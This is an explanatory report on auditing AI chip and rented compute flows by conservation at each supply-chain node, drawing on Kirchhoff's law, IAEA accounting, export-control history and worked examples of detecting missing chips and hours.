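# Auditing AI chip and compute flows by conservation at each node: what Kirchhoff's current law offers and where it fails

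## What is Kirchhoff's current law, and why would anyone apply it to AI chips?

Kirchhoff's current law is the rule that the current flowing into a junction in an electrical circuit equals the current flowing out of it. The German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff described it in 1845, and engineers still use it, mostly to calculate unmeasured currents from measured ones.

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The chips change hands several times before anyone switches them on. At each stop an auditor can compare how many chips came in with how many went out, as an electrician does with current at a junction.

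Applying the law to chips is an analogy. The arithmetic is ordinary stock-keeping, which shopkeepers and nuclear inspectors do without circuit theory. The analogy is useful because physicists know exactly which assumptions the law needs, so we can check whether each one holds in the chip trade.

### The law at a junction

If three wires meet at a junction, and wire A carries 5 amperes towards it while wire B carries 2 amperes away, then wire C must carry 3 amperes away. With inward currents positive and outward currents negative, the sum is 5 − 2 − 3 = 0, and it is zero for any number of wires.

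Now suppose someone puts a meter on each wire and reads 5 amperes in and 2 and 2.6 out, which leaves 0.4 unaccounted for. A meter may be wrong, there may be a fourth wire missing from the diagram, or charge may be building up at the junction. Nobody can tell which from the sum alone, and a chip auditor faces the same difficulty.

The derivation takes two steps. An ampere is one coulomb of charge per second. Draw an imaginary closed surface around the junction and call the charge inside it Q. Nobody can create or destroy net charge, so Q changes only when charge crosses the surface, and it crosses only where the wires do:

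dQ/dt = current in − current out

The second step is to assume that Q stays constant, so dQ/dt is zero and current in equals current out. LibreTexts' *Electric Circuits and Kirchoff's Laws*, an engineering textbook chapter, makes the same argument with an integral. It adds up the current over the whole surface, sets the total to zero by assuming that charge accumulates nowhere, and splits the total into contributions from the patches that the wires cross.

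ComPADRE's *Kirchhoff's principles*, a physics teaching page, explains that charge does not accumulate because like charges repel each other strongly. Circuit elements therefore stay neutral, and any build-up inside a device settles in nanoseconds or less.

Chips, unlike electric charges, do not repel one another, so they can pile up in a warehouse, and their owner may have good reasons to leave them there for months. The assumption that nothing accumulates at a node therefore hardly applies to chips, although conservation carries over fairly well.

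### Storage and the capacitor

The equation with dQ/dt in it is a form of the continuity equation. Eisenberg (2024), in *Kirchhoff's Current Law and the Continuity Equation*, calls it the more general result, since it allows for accumulation when currents and voltages vary. Kirchhoff's law is the case in which storage does not change. For goods, which people count over a period and not at an instant, the general form becomes:

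closing stock − opening stock = chips in − chips out

A capacitor, which consists of two metal plates separated by an insulating gap, shows the difference between Kirchhoff's law and the continuity equation. Suppose a steady current of 2 amperes flows onto the left plate and off the right plate for three seconds. Kirchhoff's law holds for a box drawn around the whole capacitor, because 2 amperes enter and 2 leave. It fails for a box drawn around the left plate alone, because 2 amperes enter and no charge crosses the gap. After three seconds, that plate holds 6 extra coulombs. The continuity equation holds for both boxes because it accounts for stored charge.

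Both ComPADRE and LibreTexts make the law hold by treating the capacitor as one element containing both plates. This works because the right plate has lost exactly the 6 coulombs that the left plate gained, so the element as a whole has stored no net charge.

A warehouse resembles one plate of a capacitor. If it receives 2,000 chips a week and ships none, it holds 6,000 more after three weeks, and its outflow doesn't match its inflow in any of those weeks. Drawing a larger box around both plates of a capacitor restores the law because their charges cancel, but there are no negative chips to cancel the 6,000. A larger box does remove shipments between two firms inside it from the sum, but somebody still has to count the stock.

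An auditor also can't wait for the flows to settle, as an electrician can. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. When sales grow like that, the quantity in transit and in storage grows too, even if each chip waits no longer than earlier ones did.

### Why governments want the count

The most immediate reason is export control. The United States had earlier restricted particular Chinese companies and some manufacturing equipment, and in October 2022 it extended its controls to advanced AI chips as a class. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires exporters to have a licence to send high-performance chips, or computers that contain them, to China. Officials were to review most applications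 with a presumption of denial. The bureau cited China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons design, and its use of AI for surveillance.

The US has since both tightened and loosened the rules. Nvidia, the largest designer, made chips for China that fell just below the 2022 limits, and the bureau closed that gap in October 2023. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that most AI chips need. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the research arm of the US Congress, it would have given companies a separate cumulative allowance of computing power for each country in most of the world. Enforcing these allowances would have required the kind of running count this report examines. The Trump administration announced in May 2025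 that it would not enforce the rule.

That administration had by then tightened control of the H20, a slower Nvidia chip made for China, and in August 2025 it approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 it began considering sales of the faster H200 case by case, with testing in a US laboratory and a 25% import tariff. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) treats the legality of this arrangement as debatable. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and had then stopped shipping them.

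A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, because the chips might be sent on elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company that US authorities are investigating over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

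Because export rules change, an auditor needs the date of each flow as well as the totals. The H800, one of the chips Nvidia made for China, was legal to export there in January 2023, but a year later exporting it required a licence. An H800 in a Shanghai rack may therefore be legal or contraband, depending on when it crossed the border.

Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide neither ability.

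A second reason is still hypothetical. If states agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that its rivals had declared all their chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the total number of AI chips in use as something a verification system could track. It says such a system is more feasible because one company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Ansari describes proposals for an international AI agency and a chip agreement, both modeled on nuclear precedents, and says all such schemes are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

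### Who handles a chip

Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon usually don't own the factories that make their chips. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that the designer sends design files to a foundry, which prints many copies of the processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon typically 300 millimetres across. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die. Some dies are defective, and the share that work is called the yield. TSMC of Taiwan is the foundry for nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

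SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory. They ship it to a packager, which joins the memory and die into a finished chip. TSMC usually does the packaging too. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

Finished chips go to a company such as Dell or Supermicro, which mounts them in servers, often eight to a machine. Nvidia also sells complete servers, but *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the methods paper behind Epoch AI's sales dataset, cites an estimate that these brought in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue in 2023. Most Nvidia chips therefore pass through at least one other company before they are used.

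Distributors buy in bulk and supply smaller sellers. Resellers supply the final buyers, sometimes with used equipment. A cloud is a company that keeps chips in its own data centres and rents out time on them. Its customer, the tenant, may use a great many chips without taking delivery of any. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is by far the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, and You et al. estimate that the two main campuses serving it hold about 1.3 million of them.

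Not every chip passes through all of these firms. Google has its TPU chips made through Broadcom, a chip company that places the orders with TSMC, and has put most of them in its own data centres, so there are few junctions to check. When a distributor sells a server to a reseller in one country for a buyer in another, there are many more junctions, and checking each one depends on a different firm's records.

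### Adding up unlike chips

An old chip and a new one may differ tenfold in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in late 2022. You et al. measure that capacity as the peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. On this scale, an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.32 and an Amazon Trainium2 as about two thirds. Newer chips can count as more than one. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

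H100-equivalents suit a government that wants to know how much computing power a country holds, but they are a poor unit for the balance. A shortfall of 1,000 H100-equivalents could be 1,000 missing H100s or about 3,100 missing A100s, and a surplus of one model can hide a shortage of another. It is safer to balance each model separately in whole chips and convert afterwards.

The conversion also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

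Even an auditor who counts only whole chips has to define what counts as one chip. In late 2025 Huang announced that Nvidia had shipped 6 million of its Blackwell processors outside China. You et al. worked out that he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so the actual number of chips was 3 million. An auditor who compared the 6 million with buyers' receipts for 3 million would have concluded that half the chips were missing, even if none had been stolen.

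### Four conditions for an audit

Kirchhoff's law works as a check on a circuit because four conditions hold closely enough. The chip trade violates all four to some degree.

1. **Nobody creates or destroys the quantity unseen.** Outsiders can only estimate how many working chips a foundry gets from its wafers, and even the dataset of You and colleagues makes no allowance for chips that fail or retire.
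2. **The stocks are known.** Chips sit in warehouses when the grid cannot supply enough power to run them, as Epoch AI notes, and their owners have no general duty to publish how many.
3. **Every connection is known.** Smugglers took somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, over routes that appear in nobody's declared accounts.
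4. **All the flows cover the same period.** Companies close their books on different dates, and a buyer may install a chip months after the seller has booked the sale.

Timing can produce very large false alarms, though it looks like the least serious of these. Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 were about 65% more than in the quarter before, which implies about 485,000 in the second quarter. If the receiving side logged every chip exactly one quarter late, its third-quarter books would show about 315,000 fewer chips than Broadcom's, even though none were missing. An auditor can correct for this by counting chips in transit as a separate stock, if both sides date their records. Hidden connections are harder to correct for, because the people who run them have an incentive to keep them off the diagram.

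## How is a chip account balanced at each point in the supply chain?

To run this check, an auditor takes one node, one model of chip and one period, and fills in six numbers:

unexplained difference = opening stock + chips made + chips received − chips shipped − chips retired − closing stock

The answer is zero if no chip has gone missing and nobody has miscounted. A positive answer means the node holds fewer chips than it should, and a negative answer means it holds more.

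The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, does the same calculation in two steps. According to its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, the accountant starts from the last physical count, adds every increase and subtracts every decrease to get the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The site's operator then counts what is actually there, and the accountant subtracts that count from the book inventory.

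That second count has to be independent of the books. If a reseller copies its closing stock from its own ledger, the difference is always zero, because the bookkeeper calculated the closing stock from the other five numbers.

### From wafers to finished chips

The sum only works in a single unit, and at the foundry and the packager the unit changes twice. Wafers become dies, dies become chips, and both steps produce scrap. Epoch AI works backwards from the finished chips:

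wafers used = finished chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Nvidia's B200, for example, contains two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Roughly 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, enough for 30 chips if all of them worked. In its cost model for the B200, Epoch AI puts the die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%, and the packaging yield between 65% and 95%.

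Suppose the packaging yield is 80%. To finish 100,000 chips, the packager must attempt 125,000, which takes 250,000 good dies. To get those, the foundry must print about 417,000 dies on about 6,900 wafers. The 25,000 failed packages contain 50,000 good dies as well as memory, and nobody can recover either.

Dies balance if someone counts the scrap. Of the 417,000 dies, 200,000 are in finished chips, 50,000 are in failed packages and 167,000 were defective from the start. But an outsider who knows only the number of wafers has to guess the yields, and across Epoch AI's ranges, 6,900 wafers could produce anywhere from 54,000 to 138,000 chips. Someone could steal several thousand chips without the total falling outside that range. Starting the account with chips that have passed their final test, and having an inspector check that the rejects really are rejects, is much safer.

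The IAEA makes a similar distinction. It normally expects a difference of zero at sites that handle countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and some difference at sites that process material in bulk, because of measurement error and the nature of the process. To an outside observer, a foundry is more like a bulk site, while everyone further down the chain handles items.

Memory makers' shipments provide a partial cross-check because they limit how many chips the packager can have finished. Each B200 carries eight stacks of memory, so 125,000 packaging attempts use a million stacks.

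The packager also holds a good deal of unfinished stock. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry completes a die about 10 weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale. At any moment the packager has loose dies, memory waiting for dies, half-finished packages and finished chips, and each needs its own line in the account. An auditor who adds a quarter's dies to the same quarter's chips will count some of the silicon twice.

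### Servers, resale, rental and scrap

From here on, the conserved unit is the finished chip. Nvidia usually delivers its chips to server makers already mounted on boards or trays. A server usually holds eight chips. At that ratio, 60,000 chips make 7,500 servers, so the auditor should multiply the number of servers in each shipment by eight before entering it.

The confusion between chips and dies returns with larger machines. Nvidia's current rack holds 72 chips, or 144 dies. In 2025 the company said it would count dies from its Rubin generation onwards, and SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, pointed out that a rack with the same 72 chips would then be called NVL144. But in January 2026 Nvidia was still calling the new rack NVL72, according to Lockwood's notes on the chip. A delivery note for 144 GPUs could therefore mean one rack if it counts dies, or two if it counts chips.

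A reseller normally sells servers unchanged, so its arithmetic is the simplest in the chain. It still has to count chips, not just servers, because it may break up a server and sell the parts separately.

A cloud provider's chip account is mostly a large, slowly changing stock, and chips leave it mainly through retirement. The computing time the provider sells needs a separate account.

Retirement is also when chips most easily drop out of the records. A cloud provider that removes 3,000 old chips may crush them, store them or sell them to a dealer, but only the crushed chips cease to exist. The account should move the rest to another node, either a scrap store or a second-hand dealer, and keep them in the system's total. The IAEA likewise requires a state's first report to include nuclear material in the waste that its sites retain.

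### Why money does not balance

Every seller charges more than it paid, so a node takes in more money than it pays out even when it ships exactly as many chips as it receives. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the around $6,400 to memory, $900 to the logic dies and about $1,000 to parts lost in failed packages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000* reported that Huang gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell chip. He later said that prices would vary because Nvidia sells whole systems. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.0% across all its products for the quarter that ended in July.

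The gap between cost and price matters most for inventory, because under US accounting rules companies generally value unsold goods at what they cost to make. Nvidia's books would show 100,000 unsold B200s as roughly $640 million. An auditor who divided that by a selling price of $35,000 would conclude that Nvidia had about 18,000 chips in stock.

A cash account can also balance when the chip account doesn't. Suppose a reseller buys 18,000 chips at $35,000 each and sells 12,000 of them at $52,500. It has paid and received $630 million, so the cash account doesn't show that 6,000 chips are unaccounted for. There is also no single price for converting dollars into chips, since Epoch AI assumes that the largest cloud companies pay less per chip than the average customer.

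### A chain with 4,000 chips missing

In this example, a small supply chain handles one model of chip for one quarter, with none in transit when the quarter starts or ends. The manufacturer (the designer, foundry and packager combined) starts with no finished chips and makes 100,000. It keeps 10,000, sends 60,000 to a server maker and sends 30,000 directly to a cloud. The server maker sends 40,000 to the cloud and 18,000 to a reseller. The reseller ships 12,000 to a buyer, who still has them. At the end of the quarter, somebody counts the chips at every site.

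| Node | Opening stock | Made or received | Shipped | Retired | Closing stock | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 0 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Server maker | 5,000 | 60,000 | 58,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Reseller | 0 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 2,000 | **4,000** |
| Cloud | 200,000 | 70,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 267,000 | 0 |
| Buyer | 0 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Whole system | 205,000 | 260,000 | 160,000 | 3,000 | 298,000 | **4,000** |

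The reseller received 18,000 chips and can account for 14,000. The missing 4,000 would fill 500 servers.

In the bottom row, the 260,000 chips made or received consist of 100,000 new chips and 160,000 from other nodes. Those 160,000 also appear in the next column as shipments. Each internal transfer is added once and subtracted once, so the transfers cancel, leaving 205,000 + 100,000 − 3,000 − 298,000 = 4,000. An auditor who knew only production, retirements and stocks would calculate the shortage correctly but couldn't tell in which of five places it occurred.

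Even the node-by-node account shows only where the records stop matching. The reseller may have sold the chips off the books, or someone may have stolen them from its warehouse. The IAEA likewise treats an unexplained difference as an estimate of how much material someone could have diverted, not as evidence in itself that anyone did.

Transfers cancel only if the sender and receiver record the same number. Suppose the server maker ships 18,000 chips but the reseller records receiving only 14,000. Both companies' accounts then balance, and neither shows the missing 4,000. Under an IAEA rule, the receiver first books the delivery at the sender's figure, then reports any difference from its own measurement as a separate entry. The reseller would have to book 18,000 chips and declare 4,000 short, so the auditor would at least know which delivery to investigate.

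A shortage also shows up only once. The reseller's next account opens with the 2,000 chips counted, so the missing 4,000 no longer affect the balance. Unless someone keeps a separate running list of past differences, a reseller that loses chips every quarter will seem to have only a small problem each time.

### The same chain as a matrix

A table is enough for five nodes. For thousands of firms, it is easier to record who supplies whom separately from the quantities, as engineers do for large circuits. The supply links form a matrix with a row for each node and a column for each flow. Each entry is +1 if the flow arrives at the node, −1 if it leaves and 0 otherwise. The numbers under the headings are thousands of chips.

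| | Production (100) | Manufacturer to server maker (60) | Manufacturer to cloud (30) | Server maker to cloud (40) | Server maker to reseller (18) | Reseller to buyer (12) | Cloud to scrap (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server maker | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reseller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cloud | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
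| Buyer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Call this matrix A, the list of flows f, and the list of changes in stock Δs. The unexplained differences are then:

u = A f − Δs

Multiplying A by f gives each node's net inflow in thousands, (10, 2, 6, 67, 12). The stocks rose by (10, 2, 2, 67, 12). Subtracting the stock increases from the net inflows gives u = (0, 0, 4, 0, 0), where the 4 is again the reseller's 4,000.

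Adding two rows treats their nodes as one, and the flow between them cancels because it is +1 in one row and −1 in the other. Adding all five rows leaves only production and scrap.

Auditors can also use the equations to calculate missing figures, which is how engineers mostly use Kirchhoff's law. If nobody recorded the reseller's sales, an auditor could infer them from its receipts and stocks. The result would be 16,000, which is wrong, but the reseller's account would balance perfectly, so an equation used to calculate a figure can't also check it.

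Node balances alone are not enough to confirm which route a chip took. Suppose 1,000 of the chips recorded as going directly from the manufacturer to the cloud really went through the server maker. The manufacturer still shipped 90,000 and the cloud still received 70,000, while the server maker took in and sent out 1,000 more than recorded. All five differences stay the same, so the auditor needs the records of individual transfers to confirm the route.

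### Location, ownership and use

A cloud company that "has" 267,000 chips may house them, own them or have the use of them. Location, ownership and use form three different networks, and much public data on chips mixes them up.

Singapore is the best-known case of chips being billed in one country and shipped to another. Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of revenue there in its fiscal year 2025, compared with $17.1 billion in China, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. A Singaporean minister responded to suspicions of smuggling by saying that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered to the country. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) explains that global companies often bill through a regional hub and ship elsewhere. In a more recent quarterly filing, NVIDIA (2026) assigns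 revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, but warns that the chips may have gone elsewhere, so neither method shows where they are.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI could trace about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to an owning company, but had identified facilities housing only 15%, partly because it looked only for large sites. A data centre's developer and outside investors may own its chips jointly with the company that controls them, so Epoch AI assigns the chips to the controlling company without applying a strict legal test.

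The company using a chip is often not its owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very little of that hardware, most of which belonged to Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. A chip can also be rented more than once before it reaches its user, since Microsoft itself rents chips from smaller clouds and rents them out again. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States, but cautions that location does not establish who uses it, because many of the machines are open to remote customers.

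Moving a chip by lorry changes its location but not its owner, selling a data centre changes the owner of its chips but not their location, and a new tenant changes neither. Each network therefore needs its own matrix, and an account that mixes numbers from two of them can be badly wrong. Suppose a Singapore reseller buys 18,000 chips and has them sent straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. An auditor who took the receipts from the reseller's invoices and the closing stock from a visit to its Singapore warehouse would report 18,000 chips missing.

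Which network a government needs depends on the law it wants to enforce. The US controls of October 2022 dealt mainly with where chips go. The rule of November 2026 also covers who uses them, so a perfect record of chip locations would not show whether a cloud provider was complying with it.

### Where to draw the boundary

A node is any area the auditor draws a boundary around. The IAEA requires that the operator of such an area be able to determine every transfer across the boundary and, when necessary, the stock inside it. Movements within the boundary are not reported.

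Suppose the cloud provider in the example moves 20,000 chips from a data centre in Virginia to one in Malaysia. If the account covers the whole firm, its balance doesn't change. If each site is a separate node, 20,000 chips leave one and arrive at the other. If each country is a node, the move is an export from the United States and an import into Malaysia. If the provider instead sells the Virginia building with its chips inside, the firm's balance changes but the site's doesn't.

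Countries are the natural unit for export control, but balancing chip accounts by country can hide a shortage from the government that cares most about it. If the manufacturer, the server maker and the cloud are in one country, and the reseller and its buyer are in another, the exporting country opens with 205,000 chips, makes 100,000, exports 18,000, retires 3,000 and closes with 284,000, so its account balances. The entire shortage of 4,000 chips is in the importing country's account, and the exporting government can't detect it unless it can see that account.

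Smaller areas locate a shortage more precisely but need more paperwork. An auditor who treats the whole example as one node needs production, retirements and the stock counts. Splitting it into five nodes also requires reliable records of five transfers, and a real supply chain has far more transfers. Under the IAEA's compromise, most nuclear sites form a single area, a large and complicated plant may have several, and a state can combine a number of small locations into one. The same approach would suit chips, with a separate area for each big data centre and a shared one for, say, a city's universities.

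### Totals and serial numbers

So far the account has used only totals. With serial numbers, the auditor can compare lists and identify which 4,000 chips the reseller is missing. If a customs officer later finds one of them in another country, the officer can trace it to the reseller by its serial number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, so that every firm in the chain has a reason to check its customers.

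Lists also expose substitutions. If the reseller fills the gap with 4,000 chips of the same model from another supplier and keeps that purchase off its books, its list will still be wrong even though its total is correct again. Checking lists in effect applies the conservation law to each chip separately, since a chip can be at only one node at a time.

A list also makes inspection easier. Without one, somebody has to count 267,000 chips to check the cloud's total, and a miscount of 1.5% would be as large as the whole shortage in the example. With a list, an inspector can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 4,000 of the 267,000 were missing, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 40 were missing, the chance would be about 3%. Random checks are therefore good at finding large diversions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* relies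 on this when it argues that inspectors need not check every chip, because a frontier training run needs a great many.

Sampling from a list cannot find chips that were never on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips with built-in compliance hardware, proposes additional random visits to find them. Inspectors would look for unregistered clusters in data centres and unregistered chips on factory production lines. They would also check that registered owners still control their chips.

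A registry has to record the serial number of each chip. If it records only the numbers on server cases, a technician can remove eight chips without changing the registry entry. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme that tracks each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Ansari would continue tracking until the chip is destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry that also stores each chip's owner, place of use and declared purpose, which would put all three networks in one file.

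No such registry exists for the roughly 20 million chips shipped by late 2025, so any account that includes them needs an opening stock from another source. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest self-reports backed by physical inspection, followed by continuous monitoring of the chips found. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers can spread a training run over many sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors to test whether the self-reports are complete. Where those records give only quantities, the cloud's 200,000 older chips would have to enter the account as a total until someone read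 each chip's identifying number in the racks.

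## Can computing time rented from clouds be balanced as well?

A cloud's chip account may stay the same for months while its customers change. To track the customers, an auditor needs a separate account in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.

A chip leaves the factory once and lasts for years, but a data centre produces chip-hours continuously and cannot store them. If a chip has no work between two and three in the morning, that hour is lost.

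Computing time cannot be stored, so the arithmetic is simpler than it is for chips. There is no opening or closing stock to count, and the storage term that keeps Kirchhoff's law from holding for chips is zero. All the computing time a cloud produces in a month is either used or lost that month, and in this respect it resembles electric current more closely than chips do. However, an unused hour leaves no buyer, invoice or object for the auditor to check.

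### A month's account for one cloud

The balance for a cloud is:

chips × hours = time sold + time used internally + idle time + downtime + unexplained difference

Suppose a cloud runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 720 hours. It produces 7.2 million chip-hours. It sells 5.0 million, uses 1.0 million for its own work, leaves 0.6 million idle and loses 0.4 million to faults and repairs. These add up to 7.0 million, which leaves 0.2 million unexplained.

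That is the output of about 278 chips running all month, or of all 10,000 chips running for 20 hours, and the balance is the same in both cases.

The left side of the equation should also count chips only from the time they start running. If the cloud switches on 1,000 new chips halfway through the month, they add 360,000 chip-hours, not 720,000. Chips that it has bought but not yet installed add none. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned chips worth about 5.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running. An auditor who multiplied all the chips Google owned by the hours in the month would overstate its capacity by nearly half.

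### Idle time as a balancing entry

The cloud in the example could hide its 0.2 million missing chip-hours by reporting 0.8 million idle hours instead of 0.6 million. The account would then balance, and no customer could contradict the idle figure. An auditor can at least check the hours the cloud sold by comparing its invoices with its customers' records.

Many clouds might do this without meaning to deceive anyone, by calculating idle time as capacity minus the other entries. The reseller that copies its closing stock from its ledger makes the same mistake.

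The cloud in the previous section's example had 267,000 chips, which produce about 192 million chip-hours in 30 days. Wrongly recording just 1% of those hours as idle would hide the work of 2,670 chips for the whole month.

A large idle entry can also be genuine. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* describes reports since early 2024 of idle computing centres in China, while the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek complained of too little computing power. So the auditor can't reject a figure just because it is high, and somebody has to measure idle time independently.

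### Subletting

Microsoft's rentals from smaller clouds can be large. Epoch AI concludes that it is almost certainly CoreWeave's biggest customer.

Suppose a small cloud sells 5.0 million chip-hours to a larger one, which resells 4.5 million to an AI developer, uses 0.3 million and leaves 0.2 million unused. The larger cloud's account balances even though it holds none of the chips. But adding up the two clouds' sales would give 9.5 million chip-hours, when the data centre sold only 5.0 million. A national total should therefore count each hour once, either where the chip is or where the final user is.

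The routes can also overlap. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis to Anthropic, and it has a contract to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October. Google also rents chips to Anthropic. Anthropic could in principle get time on a SpaceX chip directly or through Google, and an auditor could tell which only from contracts that identify the chips.

Prices are a poor substitute for records of computing time. Google's contract with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for what Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI assumes a rate of about $1.34 for Meta's rentals at the end of 2025. An auditor who used Meta's rate to convert Google's payments into hours would overestimate the hours more than threefold.

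These deals don't move any chips, so computing time can be sublet across a border without passing through customs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud. Running all month, those chips produce 10.8 million chip-hours. A registry of chip locations could list all of them correctly without showing that Tencent has access to them.

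Carnegie noted in May 2026 that such arrangements were neither secret nor illegal under US law at the time. The US rule of November 2026 changed that for some of them. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule requires overseas data centres with Chinese customers to identify their end users. Tang also writes that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asia. Inspectors could count Megaspeed's chips to find out whether any are missing, but the count would not show who had been using the rest.

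The amount of computing time rented can be small, and the customer of record can be a middleman. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post, says that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on Amazon cloud servers with A100 and H100 chips through a company called Yunda Technology. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 14,000 chip-hours, or about 19 chips for a month. Amazon's sales records could balance to the hour while listing Yunda, rather than the university, as the buyer.

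### Compute accounting

Even if the customer's name is right, an auditor may want to know what the customer did with the rented hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computing a party did and checking that its declared work explains nearly all of it. The paper considers treaties that restrict how states train or use AI models. If a treaty only capped the number of chips a state owned, inspectors wouldn't need to examine how the chips were used.

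One of their methods starts from active chip-hours and converts the declared work into the same unit:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming.

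Suppose the tenant who rented the 5.0 million chip-hours used H100s and declares a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations an hour. At 45% utilisation, the run would take 5.0 million chip-hours, which matches the amount rented. At 50%, it would take only 4.5 million, and the tenant would have to explain the other half a million, equivalent to about 700 chips running for a month. An error of five percentage points in the assumed utilisation can therefore create a discrepancy more than twice as large as the gap in the cloud's own account.

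Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor assume a high utilisation, so that a tenant can't gain hidden capacity by programming its chips unusually well. An honest tenant with inefficient software would then fail the audit, so they suggest assuming a level that is achievable in practice and offering technical help to tenants who can't reach it.

Another of their methods is to estimate the operations from electricity use:

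total operations = ∫ power draw × operations per unit of energy dt

Balancing is difficult because energy efficiency changes with the type of work, the clock speed and even the temperature. Chips also repeat some operations during training, because recomputing an intermediate result can be quicker than fetching it from memory. The meter registers these repeats, but the declared total excludes them.

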